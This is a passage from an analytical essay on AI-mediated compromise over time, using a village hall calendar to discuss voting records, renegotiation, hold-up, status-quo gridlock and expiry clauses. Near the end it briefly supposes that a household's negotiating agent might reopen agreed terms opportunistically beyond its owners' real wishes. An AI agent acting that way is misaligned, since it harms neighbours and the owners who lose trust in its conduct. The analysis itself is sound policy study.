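Afterwards, the quiet group has 20 evenings and a strong reason to reopen the terms, even though it accepted a bet that could have won it 80. The deal looked Pareto optimal beforehand, but that doesn't make the loser willing to honour the result. Critch acknowledges that his theorem leaves out what each party could get without an agreement. If the quiet group could get 35 evenings by leaving, it would have no self-interested reason to stay.

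The groups could limit their losses in advance. If they agreed that neither would ever have fewer than 35 evenings, the winner would get 65 and each group's expected welfare would be about −0.55. They would keep roughly 70 per cent of the gain from betting, and the loser would have much less reason to leave. Without a limit, losses can build up quickly. If the groups bet at the same odds on three events and the music group was right each time, it would have over 98 of the 100 evenings. Households that later bought into the quiet side would inherit the results of bets they never made.

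The result also depends on strong assumptions. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) requires that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account, and that the machine remember its full history. If the music group had seen a letter from the council, the quiet group would want to know what was in it before betting. Critch adds that parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate their alternatives to get better terms.

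Another problem arises if the AI is better informed than the parties. Suppose it agrees with the music group that renewal has a probability of 0.8. By its own estimate, the bet gives the two groups a total expected welfare of about −1.83, compared with −1.39 for an even split. The AI would be helping the quiet group make a bet that it expects them to lose. Pitis makes this objection in general terms and suggests trying to bring the parties' beliefs together instead. In the village, the AI could show both groups its evidence before they agreed.

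Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent with shifting weights and examined its behaviour in a simple environment. Their result shows that a machine can follow the rule, but it is little evidence of whether people on the losing side would put up with it.

### Keeping a record of who has had what

An AI can also base its decisions on what each person has received so far. Klassen and colleagues call this *temporal pluralism*, in which a system serves different people's values at different times. The simplest version satisfies each person for a fair fraction of the time. Their more detailed version is the three-part scheme (status measures, a formula and a filter) used earlier to score the hall's calendar.

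The paper's example is an AI that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. Each friend's status is the number of dinners so far at a restaurant of their preferred type. After every ten dinners, the AI records all five statuses, and the score for the whole sequence is the product of all the recorded numbers. Suppose each friend likes a different cuisine and there are 20 dinners. If everyone has had two preferred dinners after ten and four after 20, the score is 2⁵ × 4⁵ = 32,768. If the counts after ten dinners are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and everyone still ends with four, the score is (3 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 1) × 4⁵ = 18,432.

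This is *periodic* scoring. *Long-term* scoring applies only at the end, and would give both sequences 1,024. *Anytime* scoring applies after every dinner and, as with the hall, gives every sequence zero. Which one to use depends partly on how long anyone should have to wait.

An AI that always scores the whole sequence from the first dinner keeps the same standard throughout, so it has no reason to drop its original plan halfway through unless something unexpected happens. It must, however, remember the earlier dinners. Counting all dinners equally, regardless of when they occur, prevents Tom's weight from falling, but it does so by ignoring his impatience. Klassen and colleagues would also allow a discounted count, or preferences about order, such as wanting dessert before the main course. They leave open which scheme is most appropriate.

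*Perpetual voting*, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, uses such a record without planning ahead. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) describes it as a series of votes in which people approve any options they like, and a rule picks each winner using information about past decisions but not future ones. Many perpetual voting rules give more weight to people who have often lost.

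Suppose each household's vote in the village has a weight of one plus the number of evenings the household has lost. Music wins the first evening by 60 to 40. Each quiet household then has a weight of 2, so quiet wins the second by 80 to 60. Music wins the third by 120 to 80. After ten evenings, music has won six and quiet has won four.

That matches what *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) calls simple proportionality, which means that each option should win in proportion to its number of supporters if preferences never change and everyone approves just one option. But the same rule fails with three groups. If 50 households want music, 30 want quiet and 20 want dancing, they get about 62, 35 and 3 evenings out of 100. The dancers get far fewer than their 20 evenings and have long *dry spells*, Lackner's term for runs of decisions that leave a person dissatisfied.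 *Perpetual Voting* finds that only a few perpetual voting rules are proportional even in simple cases like this.

A rule that chooses one evening at a time involves no long-term plan that could be broken later. But nobody can rely on a future date, so a band could not book the hall for next month. Another difficulty is that some people don't turn up to vote, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial stand-ins for them. Its model assumes a fixed list of voters, but a village's list changes over time.

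The record can also magnify drift. After 100 evenings split 60–40, each quiet household has a weight of 61 and each music household 41. If *d* = 0.03 and three quiet households switch to music, they take 3.7 per cent of the total voting weight to the other side, because their old losses still count. Someone has to decide whether they should keep that credit and how much to give newcomers.

Other researchers consider a whole series of decisions together. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies a guarantee based on how much a group could secure for each of its members if it decided a share of the rounds that matched its size. The guarantee covers groups whose members agree on only some of the decisions. An outcome that meets it always exists, but the known method of finding one searches through groups and possible decisions, which can take impractically long. The paper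 introduces a stronger guarantee that a computer can satisfy and check in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The households could then have someone other than the AI check its calendar. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies proportionality over time when people rank the options instead of approving them.

*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) examines how such guarantees can reduce total satisfaction. If the original 60 music households had the hall on all 100 evenings, the evenings each household liked would add up to 60 × 100 = 6,000. The 60–40 split gives 60 × 60 + 40 × 40 = 5,200, about 13 per cent less. An AI whose operators judged it by total satisfaction would have a reason to depart from the split every evening, even if no household had changed its mind.

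## Renegotiation and its costs

Shifting weights and voting records let an AI change the terms by formula, without asking anyone. In a renegotiation, the current parties have to accept the new terms. The talks take time, and expecting them also causes problems, because people act differently beforehand if they think the terms will reopen.

### Time, drafting and delay

Suppose the hall's 100 households meet for three hours each year to reset the calendar. The meeting takes 300 hours of their time in total, and with drift of *d* = 0.03 the proportional division can shift by at most three evenings between meetings. Meeting every five years would take an average of 60 hours a year, but the calendar could be 15 evenings out of date by the next meeting.

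Renegotiation also requires finding terms that both sides prefer to the current ones. In another formal model, Ortner (2017) treats this as a search by two players who only partly control which proposals come before them. Moderate proposals are hard to find, so the players can remain stuck with terms that both would rather replace. Early luck also has lasting effects, because the first agreements determine where the process ends up.

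Parties sometimes delay an agreement deliberately. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) models two players who can settle one issue now and another only later. If one cares more about the first issue and the other about the second, they may leave the first unsettled until they can bargain over both. In the village, the quiet households might care most about the calendar and the music households about next year's decision on a new stage. The music households would then have a reason to delay agreement on the calendar, since they could later trade a concession there for support on the stage. Partial agreements reduce the waste from delay, and when the model allows them, the players never leave an issue completely unresolved. The households might therefore move two evenings now and discuss the rest along with the stage.

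### Concealment

Parties in a negotiation have reasons to hide what they would accept. Suppose the quiet households want five more evenings and would pay up to 500 a year toward the heating to get them, while the music households would give up those evenings for 300. Any payment between 300 and 500 would leave both sides better off. But if the quiet side insists it can't pay more than 250, and the music side holds out for 550, the talks fail and the two sides lose a joint gain of 200 a year.

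Frequent renegotiation gives each side more to lose by being honest. If a side admits this year that it would pay 500, its neighbours will know to ask for that much next year.

### Investment and the hold-up problem

People may refuse to invest in an arrangement if others can reopen it once the money is spent. Suppose the music households could buy a sound system for 30 that would bring them 10 a year for five years under the present calendar. Ignoring discounting, they would gain 20. But once they have installed it, the quiet households could reopen the terms and threaten to block amplified music unless they received half the benefit. The music households would then keep only 25, which is less than they paid. If they foresee this, they won't buy the system, and neither group will benefit.

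Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. In the standard account, which Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) summarise in *Contracts as Reference Points*, each party invests too little because the contract can't specify the investment and renegotiation gives the other party some of the returns.

Fixing the terms for a period can solve the problem. If nobody can reopen the calendar for *n* years, the music households keep 10 a year during that period and 5 a year afterwards, for a total of 25 + 5*n*. They break even with one year of protection, or about two years if they discount later benefits at β = 0.9.

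The households could instead agree in the deal to repay the investment first. If the AI recorded the purchase and returned the 30 to the music households before anyone divided the rest, each side would gain 10 and the purchase would go ahead. This is easy for equipment with a receipt, but it would be much harder to price the investment of a choir that spends two years rehearsing for the hall's acoustics.

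### Damaged trust

Changing the terms can also make people feel cheated. Some of the best evidence comes from laboratory experiments on trade, which involved no AI.

Fehr and colleagues tested a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore that a contract serves as a *reference point*, shaping what people feel entitled to. People don't expect outcomes that the contract rules out, but they may hope for the best outcome it allows. If they get less than they hoped for, they may retaliate by doing the job badly, which the theory calls *shading*.

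The experimenters divided 328 students in Zurich into buyers and sellers. Each buyer chose either a fixed-price contract or a flexible one with a price range, and two sellers competed for the contract in an auction. A random draw then set the seller's cost at 20 (with probability 0.8) or 80. Under a flexible contract, the buyer picked a price from the range once both sides knew the cost. Under a fixed-price contract, the price was always too low to cover the high cost, so no trade took place when the cost was 80. Finally, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller an extra 5 and reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100, so a purely selfish seller would never choose it.

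When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94 per cent of fixed-price deals but only 75 per cent of flexible ones, although buyers paid more for the flexible deals. The average prices were 40.7 for fixed contracts and 51.1 for flexible ones. Overall, buyers earned an average of 77.9 from fixed contracts and 68.9 from flexible ones, even though fixed prices prevented some trades. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 24 chose low quality only under flexible contracts and 27 never chose it.

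The source of the terms also mattered. In another version, where a random device replaced the auction and drew prices from the same distribution, sellers shaded significantly more under fixed contracts. Similarly, *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, found that contracts stop working as reference points when their terms don't come from a competitive process. These results are a reason to doubt that households will treat a calendar imposed by an AI as fair simply because its terms are fixed, although an AI is neither an auction nor a random device.

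In the first experiment, nobody could change a contract. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, added a version in which the buyer could replace the contract after learning the cost, and the seller couldn't object. Their data, which included the original version and one with informal price announcements, came from 692 people.

The possibility of revision did no harm by itself. When costs were low, sellers with fixed contracts shaded in 6 per cent of cases whether or not revision was possible. When costs were high, buyers usually raised the price so that trade could go ahead, and 15 per cent of sellers shaded after these mutually beneficial changes. But when buyers used their power to cut an agreed price, sellers shaded in 52 per cent of cases under fixed contracts and 55 per cent under flexible ones. Buyers seldom tried this,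 so the last two figures rest on few cases.

With revision available, buyers earned more from fixed contracts (85.4) than from flexible ones (80.8). In this setting, they did better by agreeing on simple terms and changing them when necessary than by building in flexibility from the start. For the hall, this would mean a calendar of 60 and 40 evenings that both sides can revise, rather than a promise of 30 to 50 quiet evenings, which might leave the quiet households hoping for 50 each year.

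The experiment is a limited guide to village life. Participants met different partners in each round, so they had no relationship to protect. The buyer could also rewrite the contract alone, which is closer to imposing terms than to renegotiating them.

Shading also protected the sellers. A buyer who cut an agreed price from 45 to 35 would gain 10 but lose an average of 0.46 × 40 = 18.4 as shading rose from 6 to 52 per cent. An AI that guaranteed normal quality would remove that loss and make the price cut profitable. Enforcing what people deliver but not the terms they agreed can therefore encourage the stronger side to reopen those terms.

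### When the last agreement is the default

When each agreement becomes the default for the next negotiation, people might refuse changes that would benefit them, even if talks were free and everybody were honest.

Suppose the music and quiet groups decide every year whether to open the hall in winter. Last year's decision stands unless both groups vote to change it. Fuel prices affect what they want, and the numbers below give each group's gain from opening the hall instead of closing it.

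| Year | Probability | Music group | Quiet group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fuel | 1/4 | +3 | +1 |
| Normal | 1/2 | +2 | −2 |
| Expensive fuel | 1/4 | −1 | −3 |

The groups want different things only in normal years. Neither group's values change, so *d* is zero, and both sides know all the numbers.

Imagine that the hall is closed and fuel is cheap. The quiet group would gain 1 this winter from opening it. But open would then become the default, and if next year were normal, the music group would refuse to close it again. Suppose that both groups will otherwise vote for whatever they want at the time. The expected cost to the quiet group of starting next year with the hall open, *D*, is then

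*D* = 0.5 × (2 + β*D*), so *D* = 1/(1 − 0.5β).

At β = 0.9, *D* is about 1.82, and its value this year is 0.9 × 1.82 ≈ 1.64. The quiet group therefore votes against opening the hall, even though it would enjoy an open hall this winter. By the same reasoning, if the hall is open and fuel is expensive, the music group will refuse to close it.

These refusals make the default more valuable. The quiet group now expects that an open hall would stay open for good, at an average cost of

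0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 a year.

From next year onward, that has a present value of 0.9 × 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 13.5, far more than the gain of 1 from opening the hall this winter. So the groups vote against each other every time, even though their wishes conflict in only half of all years, and the hall stays as it is.

If β is between 0.4 and 2/3, expectations alone can cause the deadlock, because straightforward voting and permanent refusal can each last if both groups expect it. If β is above 2/3, each group defends its preferred default even if it expects the other to vote straightforwardly.

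Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, proved results of this kind for a much wider range of preferences. In their model, two players choose repeatedly between two policies, called left and right. In each period:

1. A shock changes how much each player wants one policy or the other.
2. Both players vote.
3. If they agree, their choice takes effect. If they disagree, the previous policy stays.
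4. Whichever policy is in force becomes the default for the next period.

Dziuda and Loeper's 2011 working paper gives a numerical example with β = 0.95. Each player's preference is a number, which is positive when the player prefers right. The players' average preferences are 1 and 0.01, and the same random shock, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, is added to both. The players disagree only when the shock falls between −1 and −0.01, which happens 34 per cent of the time.

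The players' votes conflict much more often. According to the working paper, the first player votes for left only if their preference is below −1.25, and the second votes for right only if theirs is above 0.8. Their votes therefore conflict whenever the shock is between −2.25 and 0.79, which happens 77 per cent of the time.

The second player defends left as the default despite slightly preferring right on average. The default only matters when the players disagree, and in those cases the second player always prefers left. A party's average preference can therefore be a poor guide to which default it will defend.

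The true figure for this example may be even higher than 77 per cent. In the model, each player's cut-off *c* must satisfy

*c*(1 − β*P*) = −β*M*,

where *P* is the probability that the votes conflict, and *M* is the player's preference weighted by probability and added up over the shocks that cause a conflict. The printed cut-offs don't satisfy this equation. Solving it gives cut-offs of about −3.4 and 1.1, with the votes conflicting about 86 per cent of the time. The feedback is the same on either calculation.

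Patience alone would not produce complete gridlock. If the other player still agreed to a change from time to time, a default would last only until the next agreement, so the benefit of defending it would be limited, however patient the players were. But patience makes each player more protective, so agreements become rarer and defaults last longer, which makes the players more protective still. The working paper proves that sufficiently patient players whose preferences are far enough apart end up voting against each other almost every time. The published article finds that gridlock is possible even between players with arbitrarily similar preferences, if they are patient enough and certain other conditions hold.

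A default set outside the negotiation removes the motive for this behaviour. Suppose the hall closes again at the start of every winter, whatever happened the year before. The quiet group can now agree to open it in a cheap-fuel year without risking anything later. In each such year, the quiet group gains 1 and the music group gains 3, compared with a hall that is always closed. An expiry clause is one way to create such a default.

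Getting both sides to adopt an outside default is harder. If the hall is open now and would stay open under gridlock, the new rule would make the music group lose an average of 0.75 a year and the quiet group gain 1.75. The quiet group would gain enough to compensate the music group, but without compensation the music group would veto the rule.

Dziuda and Loeper prove that a well-chosen outside default is at least as good for the players' total welfare as one that depends on their last agreement, if the outside default can vary with circumstances. For example, the hall might be open by default when fuel is cheap and closed when it is expensive. A fixed outside default can do worse than one based on the last agreement. In their example, this happens when conditions last a long time and differ so much that the players usually agree on what to do in each. The last agreement then tends to suit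 the current conditions. The advantage of using it as the default in these cases appears to be small.

The deadlock also depends on how many people have to consent. Under simple majority rule with a single decisive voter, that voter can change the policy at any time, so they have no need to defend a default. Requiring more people to agree makes disagreement more likely and gives each of them more reason to protect their preferred default. A compromise that every household can veto would therefore be especially hard to revise. An AI that recalculated the calendar each year from people's stated wishes would avoid this problem, because no household would have to agree to each change.

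### Renegotiation-proof agreements

Renegotiation can sometimes undermine a compromise because the parties are too willing to forgive a breach. In the coin-toss example, the threat of ending the agreement for good made whoever held power stick to an even split. But after a breach, both sides could raise their expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.707 per period by agreeing to the old terms again before the next coin toss.

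If the party in power expects this, the threat no longer deters it. Taking everything gives it 1 now and 0.707 in each later period, which is better than getting 0.707 in every period, however high β is. The threshold of 0.586 for the even split therefore holds only if the parties would not forgive a breach.

An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if it never depends on a threat that all the parties would rather drop when the time comes to carry it out. Under a strict version from Farrell and Maskin (1989), cited in Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), the agreement must never prescribe anything, even after a breach, that leaves every party worse off than another renegotiation-proof arrangement would. One way to meet such a standard is to punish the offender by giving the victim a larger share for a while. The victim then has no reason to forgive early, but the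 offender, if still in power, may refuse to give up that share.

An AI enforcer could make an offender pay a penalty. It could also carry out a harsh punishment that neither side still wanted, which would restore the original deterrent but leave both worse off after a breach. If both parties asked it to stop, its designers would have to decide whether it should follow the parties' original wishes or their current ones. If the population had changed, some of the people being punished might never have agreed to the threat.

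Pei's model leads to a different conclusion from Dziuda and Loeper's about where the default should come from. In Pei's model, two players divide a fixed amount in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing that period. If both stay flexible, they follow the default.

When the default doesn't depend on what the players do, neither will commit to demanding less than everything. With the square-root utility of the coin-toss example, their combined payoff can't exceed an average of 1 per period, although an even split would give them about 1.41. When the last successful division becomes the next default, there are equilibria in which patient players commit to half each in almost every period, provided that committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. A player who stays flexible to avoid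 that reduction risks having the other take everything, and that division would then become the default. These equilibria are renegotiation-proof in the limit, because the players would gain almost nothing by switching to another equilibrium, whatever the current default.

The models differ because they describe different dangers. Dziuda and Loeper's players fail to adjust when their preferences change, whereas Pei's have constant preferences and are tempted to demand too much. Pei shows only that a good equilibrium exists, not that real bargainers would settle on it. Dziuda and Loeper's assumptions usually fit a compromise among changing people better, but a village whose main problem was excessive demands might benefit from letting past bargains set precedents.

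### What AI changes

AI can already reduce the time it takes to find and draft terms. If 100 households could reset their calendar in the 15 minutes that a Habermas Machine round takes, they would spend a total of 25 hours instead of the 300 in the earlier example. Personal AI agents could reduce this further by bargaining with one another while their owners did something else.

If bargaining takes little time and effort, the parties could seemingly adjust a compromise constantly. At *d* = 0.03, the proportional calendar can move by at most a quarter of an evening per month, so monthly negotiation would keep it almost exactly up to date without sudden changes. This argument is strongest where the main obstacle to renegotiation is the time and effort of meeting.

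There is little direct evidence that constant adjustment would work, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments revised their drafts only within a session. The arguments for and against it rest mostly on theory.

More frequent talks would not end the deadlock over the hall's winter opening. If fuel is cheap for a whole year, the quiet group faces the same choice whether it can vote once or every day. If it agrees to open the hall now, it has to depend on the music group to close it again in a normal year. Better information wouldn't help either. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, it makes no difference what the players know about each other's preferences, so an AI that understood everyone perfectly would still face two vetoes. The AI could help by guaranteeing that the hall would close again after one winter.

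Faster bargaining may even make agreement harder to reach. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models players who repeatedly make and end binding agreements, some nested inside others, as when countries link their carbon markets. In his model, the discount factor β reflects people's patience, the time between opportunities to act, and the chance that talks break down. If automated negotiators act within seconds, β for each step moves close to 1. For example, a yearly value of 0.9 equals about 0.9997 per day.

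If the group delays agreement by one step, it loses (1 − β) times the difference in value between full agreement and the present arrangement. If that difference is 10, the group loses 1 when the next chance to agree comes in a year and about 0.003 when it comes tomorrow. When the next chance is only a day away, each party can hold out for a better division and lose almost nothing by waiting.

Heitzig does find that once a single agreement covers everyone, nobody ends it, whatever β is, even if any one member could do so alone. The parties are certain to reach full agreement if β is low enough, if there are only three of them, or if each prefers every possible full agreement to every partial one. Otherwise, they might keep forming and ending smaller agreements. Heitzig proves that they can't do this on a fixed schedule, but whether they could do it at random forever is an open question.

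His theorems assume that players can make unlimited payments to one another and that their gains from each agreement don't change. The theorems therefore only partly answer the fear that easy renegotiation always destroys commitment. They don't show that an agreement would survive new members or new preferences, and households with little money may be unable to make the payments that keep everyone in the agreement.

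Commitment also matters for investment. The music households needed terms fixed for about a year to make their sound system worth buying, or two years at β = 0.9. Slow, burdensome meetings might have given them that protection by accident. If AI agents can reopen the calendar every night, the households will have to agree explicitly on a protected period.

An agent may not pursue exactly what its owner wants. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares the relationship between people and a language model to an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify the right behaviour for every situation. A household might tell its agent to get as many quiet evenings as possible and forget to mention staying on good terms with the neighbours. The agent might then reopen the calendar whenever it can, even in ways that people would regard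 as opportunistic. Human buyers in the revision experiment, by contrast, rarely cut an agreed price.

Constant renegotiation could also favour whoever has the better agent. Suppose the music side's slightly more skilful agent wins it an extra 0.2 of an evening in each negotiation. If the households renegotiate once in five years, this hardly matters. If they renegotiate monthly and each result becomes the next default, the music side gains 2.4 evenings a year and 12 over five years, which turns a 60–40 split into 72–28. The quiet side would probably notice and resist before then. But a richer group could keep paying for a better agent, and a group that couldn't afford one would have good reason to prefer negotiating rarely.

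Giving both sides the same agent would remove the difference in skill, though not differences in what each side could get without a deal. The households could also compare the calendar with an independent count of what people want, which would show whether anybody had changed sides. A limit based only on drift would miss the problem, because at *d* = 0.03 a change of 2.4 evenings in a year could have come from real changes in people's wishes.

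## Expiry clauses

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their defaults, since a legislature can repeal a permanent law and can keep renewing a temporary one forever. An expiry clause only changes what happens if the parties can't agree. If the hall's calendar is permanent, quiet households need the music households' consent to change it, but if it ends after five years, music households need the quiet households' consent to keep it.

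The first United States Congress argued over whether its law on import duties should have an end date. Some members thought one unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal. Congress adopted an end date, which allowed those who wanted the law to end to block its renewal.

Supporters of expiry clauses expect them to make the first deal easier to reach, force people to revisit the terms, and make those who want to continue an arrangement argue for it.

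### Lower stakes in the first deal

The longer a deal will last, the more reason each side has to hold out for better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models states that first bargain over a deal and then repeatedly decide whether to keep it. This second phase is a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. States that expect to deal with each other far into the future have a stronger reason to keep their agreement, as patient parties did in the coin-toss example, but they also have a stronger reason to bargain hard and delay signing.

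Suppose the music side offers 40 evenings a year, and the quiet side thinks it might get 50 by refusing to sign for a year while the hall stays locked. Holding out costs the quiet side 40 evenings now. If the deal is permanent and β = 0.9, the ten extra evenings a year are worth

10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90,

so the quiet side will hold out if it sees more than a 44 per cent chance that the music side will give in. If the deal ends after year five, whenever they sign it, the extra evenings are worth only

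10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 31.

The quiet side should then sign at once, even if it is sure that the music side would give in.

This works only if the parties expect to start afresh in year six. If they expect the first division to set the pattern for later ones, they will fight over a five-year deal almost as hard as over a permanent one. And if they do start afresh, they may have a new standoff every five years.

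An end date can also weaken the incentive to comply. In the coin-toss example, suppose the agreement to share evenly lasts one year and the parties renew it each time with probability *p*. If they don't renew it, winner-takes-all follows. The party in power then keeps the agreement only if β*p* is at least 0.586, so at β = 0.9, *p* must be at least 0.65. With five-year agreements, the party in power is most tempted to cheat in the last year, and *p* must be at least about 0.31. An AI enforcer could prevent cheating until the agreement expired, but the parties would still have to agree on what came next.

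### Whether expiry clauses win support

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31 per cent had some time limit. Of these, 13 per cent became law, compared with 5 per cent of the permanent bills.

That gap doesn't show that the time limits helped, because legislators may add an end date when they think a bill is likely to fail. To isolate the effect, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children each legislator had. This method assumes that family size is related to the choice of an end date but not otherwise connected to whether the bill passes. They estimated an effect of 60 per cent, or about 20 per cent for a bill that already had a sunset clause. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, interpret the 60 per cent figure as a relative increase in the probability of passage,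 which would raise a 5 per cent chance to 8 per cent. The assumption about children may not hold, because family size may vary with a legislator's age, religion or party, which could affect a bill's chances in other ways.

The study also does not show whose minds the clause changed. Underhill and Ayres tested this in a randomised experiment on 1,639 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one imaginary bill, which aimed either to reduce drug overdose deaths or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The bill took a liberal, neutral or conservative approach. For overdoses, the liberal version legalised supervised places to use drugs, the neutral one trained police officers and paramedics, and the conservative one increased penalties for possession.

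The bill's expiry terms also varied. Some participants read a version with no expiry. A second group read that the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it (a standard sunset), and a third that it would expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked (a conditional sunset). In both sunset versions, expiry would restore the present law.

Across all participants, a standard sunset changed average support by −0.003 on a seven-point scale and a conditional one by +0.056. Neither effect was statistically significant. The averages for liberals and conservatives were as follows:

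| Participants and bills | No sunset | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals on conservative bills | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives on liberal bills | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals on liberal bills | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives on conservative bills | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals became more favourable to conservative bills by 0.55 points with a standard sunset and 0.63 with a conditional one, while conservatives didn't become more favourable to liberal bills. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side makes a concession that the other doesn't return. If legislators behave the same way, frequent use of sunsets could gradually make the law more conservative.

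The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the title suggests. Only about 60 conservatives read each version of the liberal bills. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors puts the effect of a standard sunset on conservatives between about −0.95 and +0.60 (95 per cent range). That range includes the 0.55 found among liberals, so conservatives might respond just as much. Conservatives also rated liberal bills without a sunset higher than liberals rated conservative bills with one, which makes it harder to call liberals the more accommodating side.

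Underhill and Ayres acknowledge that they designed the experiment to detect effects in the whole sample rather than in these subgroups, and that they didn't correct for multiple tests. Both policy goals were also fairly liberal, and the survey took place in autumn 2019, when Republicans held the Senate and the White House.

The experiment can show how describing a sunset affects survey participants' first reaction to a bill, but not whether opponents would sign a deal because it included a sunset. Participants didn't have to bargain, vote, live under the law or decide five years later whether to renew it. Legislators also know more than participants do about how often Congress renews temporary laws. Fagan and Bilgel's result could be right even if sunsets don't change public opinion, because an end date may help a bill in Congress for other reasons, such as lowering its official cost.

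Among participants who read about a sunset, conservatives also thought it more likely than liberals did that Congress would keep the law even if it failed (3.60 against 2.93 on the seven-point scale). People who doubt that a law will end on the agreed date have little reason to treat that date as a concession. An AI that was certain to stop applying the terms on that date could make the concession more credible, if nobody could quietly extend its instructions.

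### The second look

The best-known argument for mandatory review is Alexander Hamilton's defense of the US Constitution's rule that the army can be funded for only two years at a time. Gersen describes how Hamilton argued in the Federalist Papers that legislators would have to debate the need for an army every two years and vote in front of their constituents, and that the opposition could use each debate to warn the public.

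Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously correct. If a policy clearly harmed the public, a later legislature might well repeal it anyway. A temporary law may also pass more easily, and legislators may examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal. A harmful policy could then last as long through a series of renewals as it would under a permanent law.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, is more sceptical. She argues that lawmakers usually can't tell in advance which provisions should expire or when, and that pressure from interest groups often keeps them from using what they have learned by the time of renewal. The number of renewal decisions is another difficulty. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen US tax provisions were due to expire, but a congressional list for 2009 to 2020 had 251, including 69 in 2010.

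Repeated renewal also has drawbacks. Kysar argues that the threat of expiry lets legislators extract more from interest groups that want to keep a provision, and that uncertainty about renewal makes planning difficult. In the hold-up example, the sound system cost 30 and brought the music households 10 a year. If they buy it at the start of a five-year calendar, they are sure of 50. By the start of year four they would be sure of only 20, so they may put off the purchase until they know whether the calendar will continue.

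From the 1970s, many American states passed laws under which public agencies would close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which twelve states had given up these reviews because they were costly, drew heavy lobbying and little public participation, and closed fewer agencies than people had hoped. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the early reviews dealt with the least useful agencies, and that the remaining ones then learned how to survive and the process became routine.

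Other work is more favourable to expiry clauses. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes how Ryan Quandt, one of the institute's own researchers, analysed state data from 1963 to 2022. He found meaningful economic gains associated with sunset laws, though the results depended heavily on the laws' design. Adler and Walker argue that Congress should regularly reauthorise the laws that give federal agencies their powers, because it otherwise leaves old grants of power in place too long. They accept that the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits in some fields.

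Gersen and Kysar disagree less about new and uncertain problems. Gersen favours temporary laws to respond to newly recognised risks, while Kysar's presumption against them is weaker for emergencies and experiments. A village that lets an AI divide the use of its hall for the first time is conducting an experiment, so even Kysar might accept an end date on the first calendar. A five-year term would also limit how outdated a fixed calendar could become.

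### What decides renewal

Hamilton's argument assumes that legislators will judge a temporary policy on its merits when it comes up for renewal. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) argues that renewal depends instead on which permanent policy would return at expiry and whether a few key politicians can accept it. In the United States, these include the president, the median member of the House majority, and the 60th senator, whose vote can overcome a filibuster.

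Suppose the hall's permanent calendar has 50 music evenings. The music side wants 60 and the quiet side wants about 55, so they agree on 55 for five years. By the time the deal ends, the quiet side wants only 40. Any new calendar needs both sides' consent, and each side prefers calendars closer to its own ideal. The quiet side now prefers 50 to 55, so it lets the deal lapse and the calendar returns to 50. The two sides can't agree on any other number, because every move away from 50 makes one of them worse off.

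If the permanent calendar had 90 music evenings instead of 50 and nothing else changed, both sides would rather have anything from 40 to 60 than go back to 90, so they would have good reason to agree on a new deal. The temporary calendar is the same in both cases and may have worked equally well.

This weakens the claim that an expiry clause puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to continue. Supporters of the old terms have little persuading to do if their opponents would hate what comes next. They may also have gained allies, because people who come to rely on a law are likely to support its renewal, as Underhill and Ayres note. But experience can still matter in Oh's model if it changes what the key people want. If a few quiet households had come to enjoy the concerts, the quiet side's ideal might have stayed at 55 and the calendar would have survived.

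### The 2017 tax cuts

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which a Republican Congress passed in December 2017, lowered individual income taxes through 23 sections that were due to expire at the end of 2025. According to Underhill and Ayres, the end dates reduced the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. This helped the bill qualify for budget reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. No Democratic senator voted for the bill, so the expiry dates helped its sponsors avoid a compromise.

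A budget watchdog predicted in 2017 that Congress would probably renew the expiring individual tax cuts. In July 2025, Republicans made most of them permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which they again passed through reconciliation and without Democratic votes.

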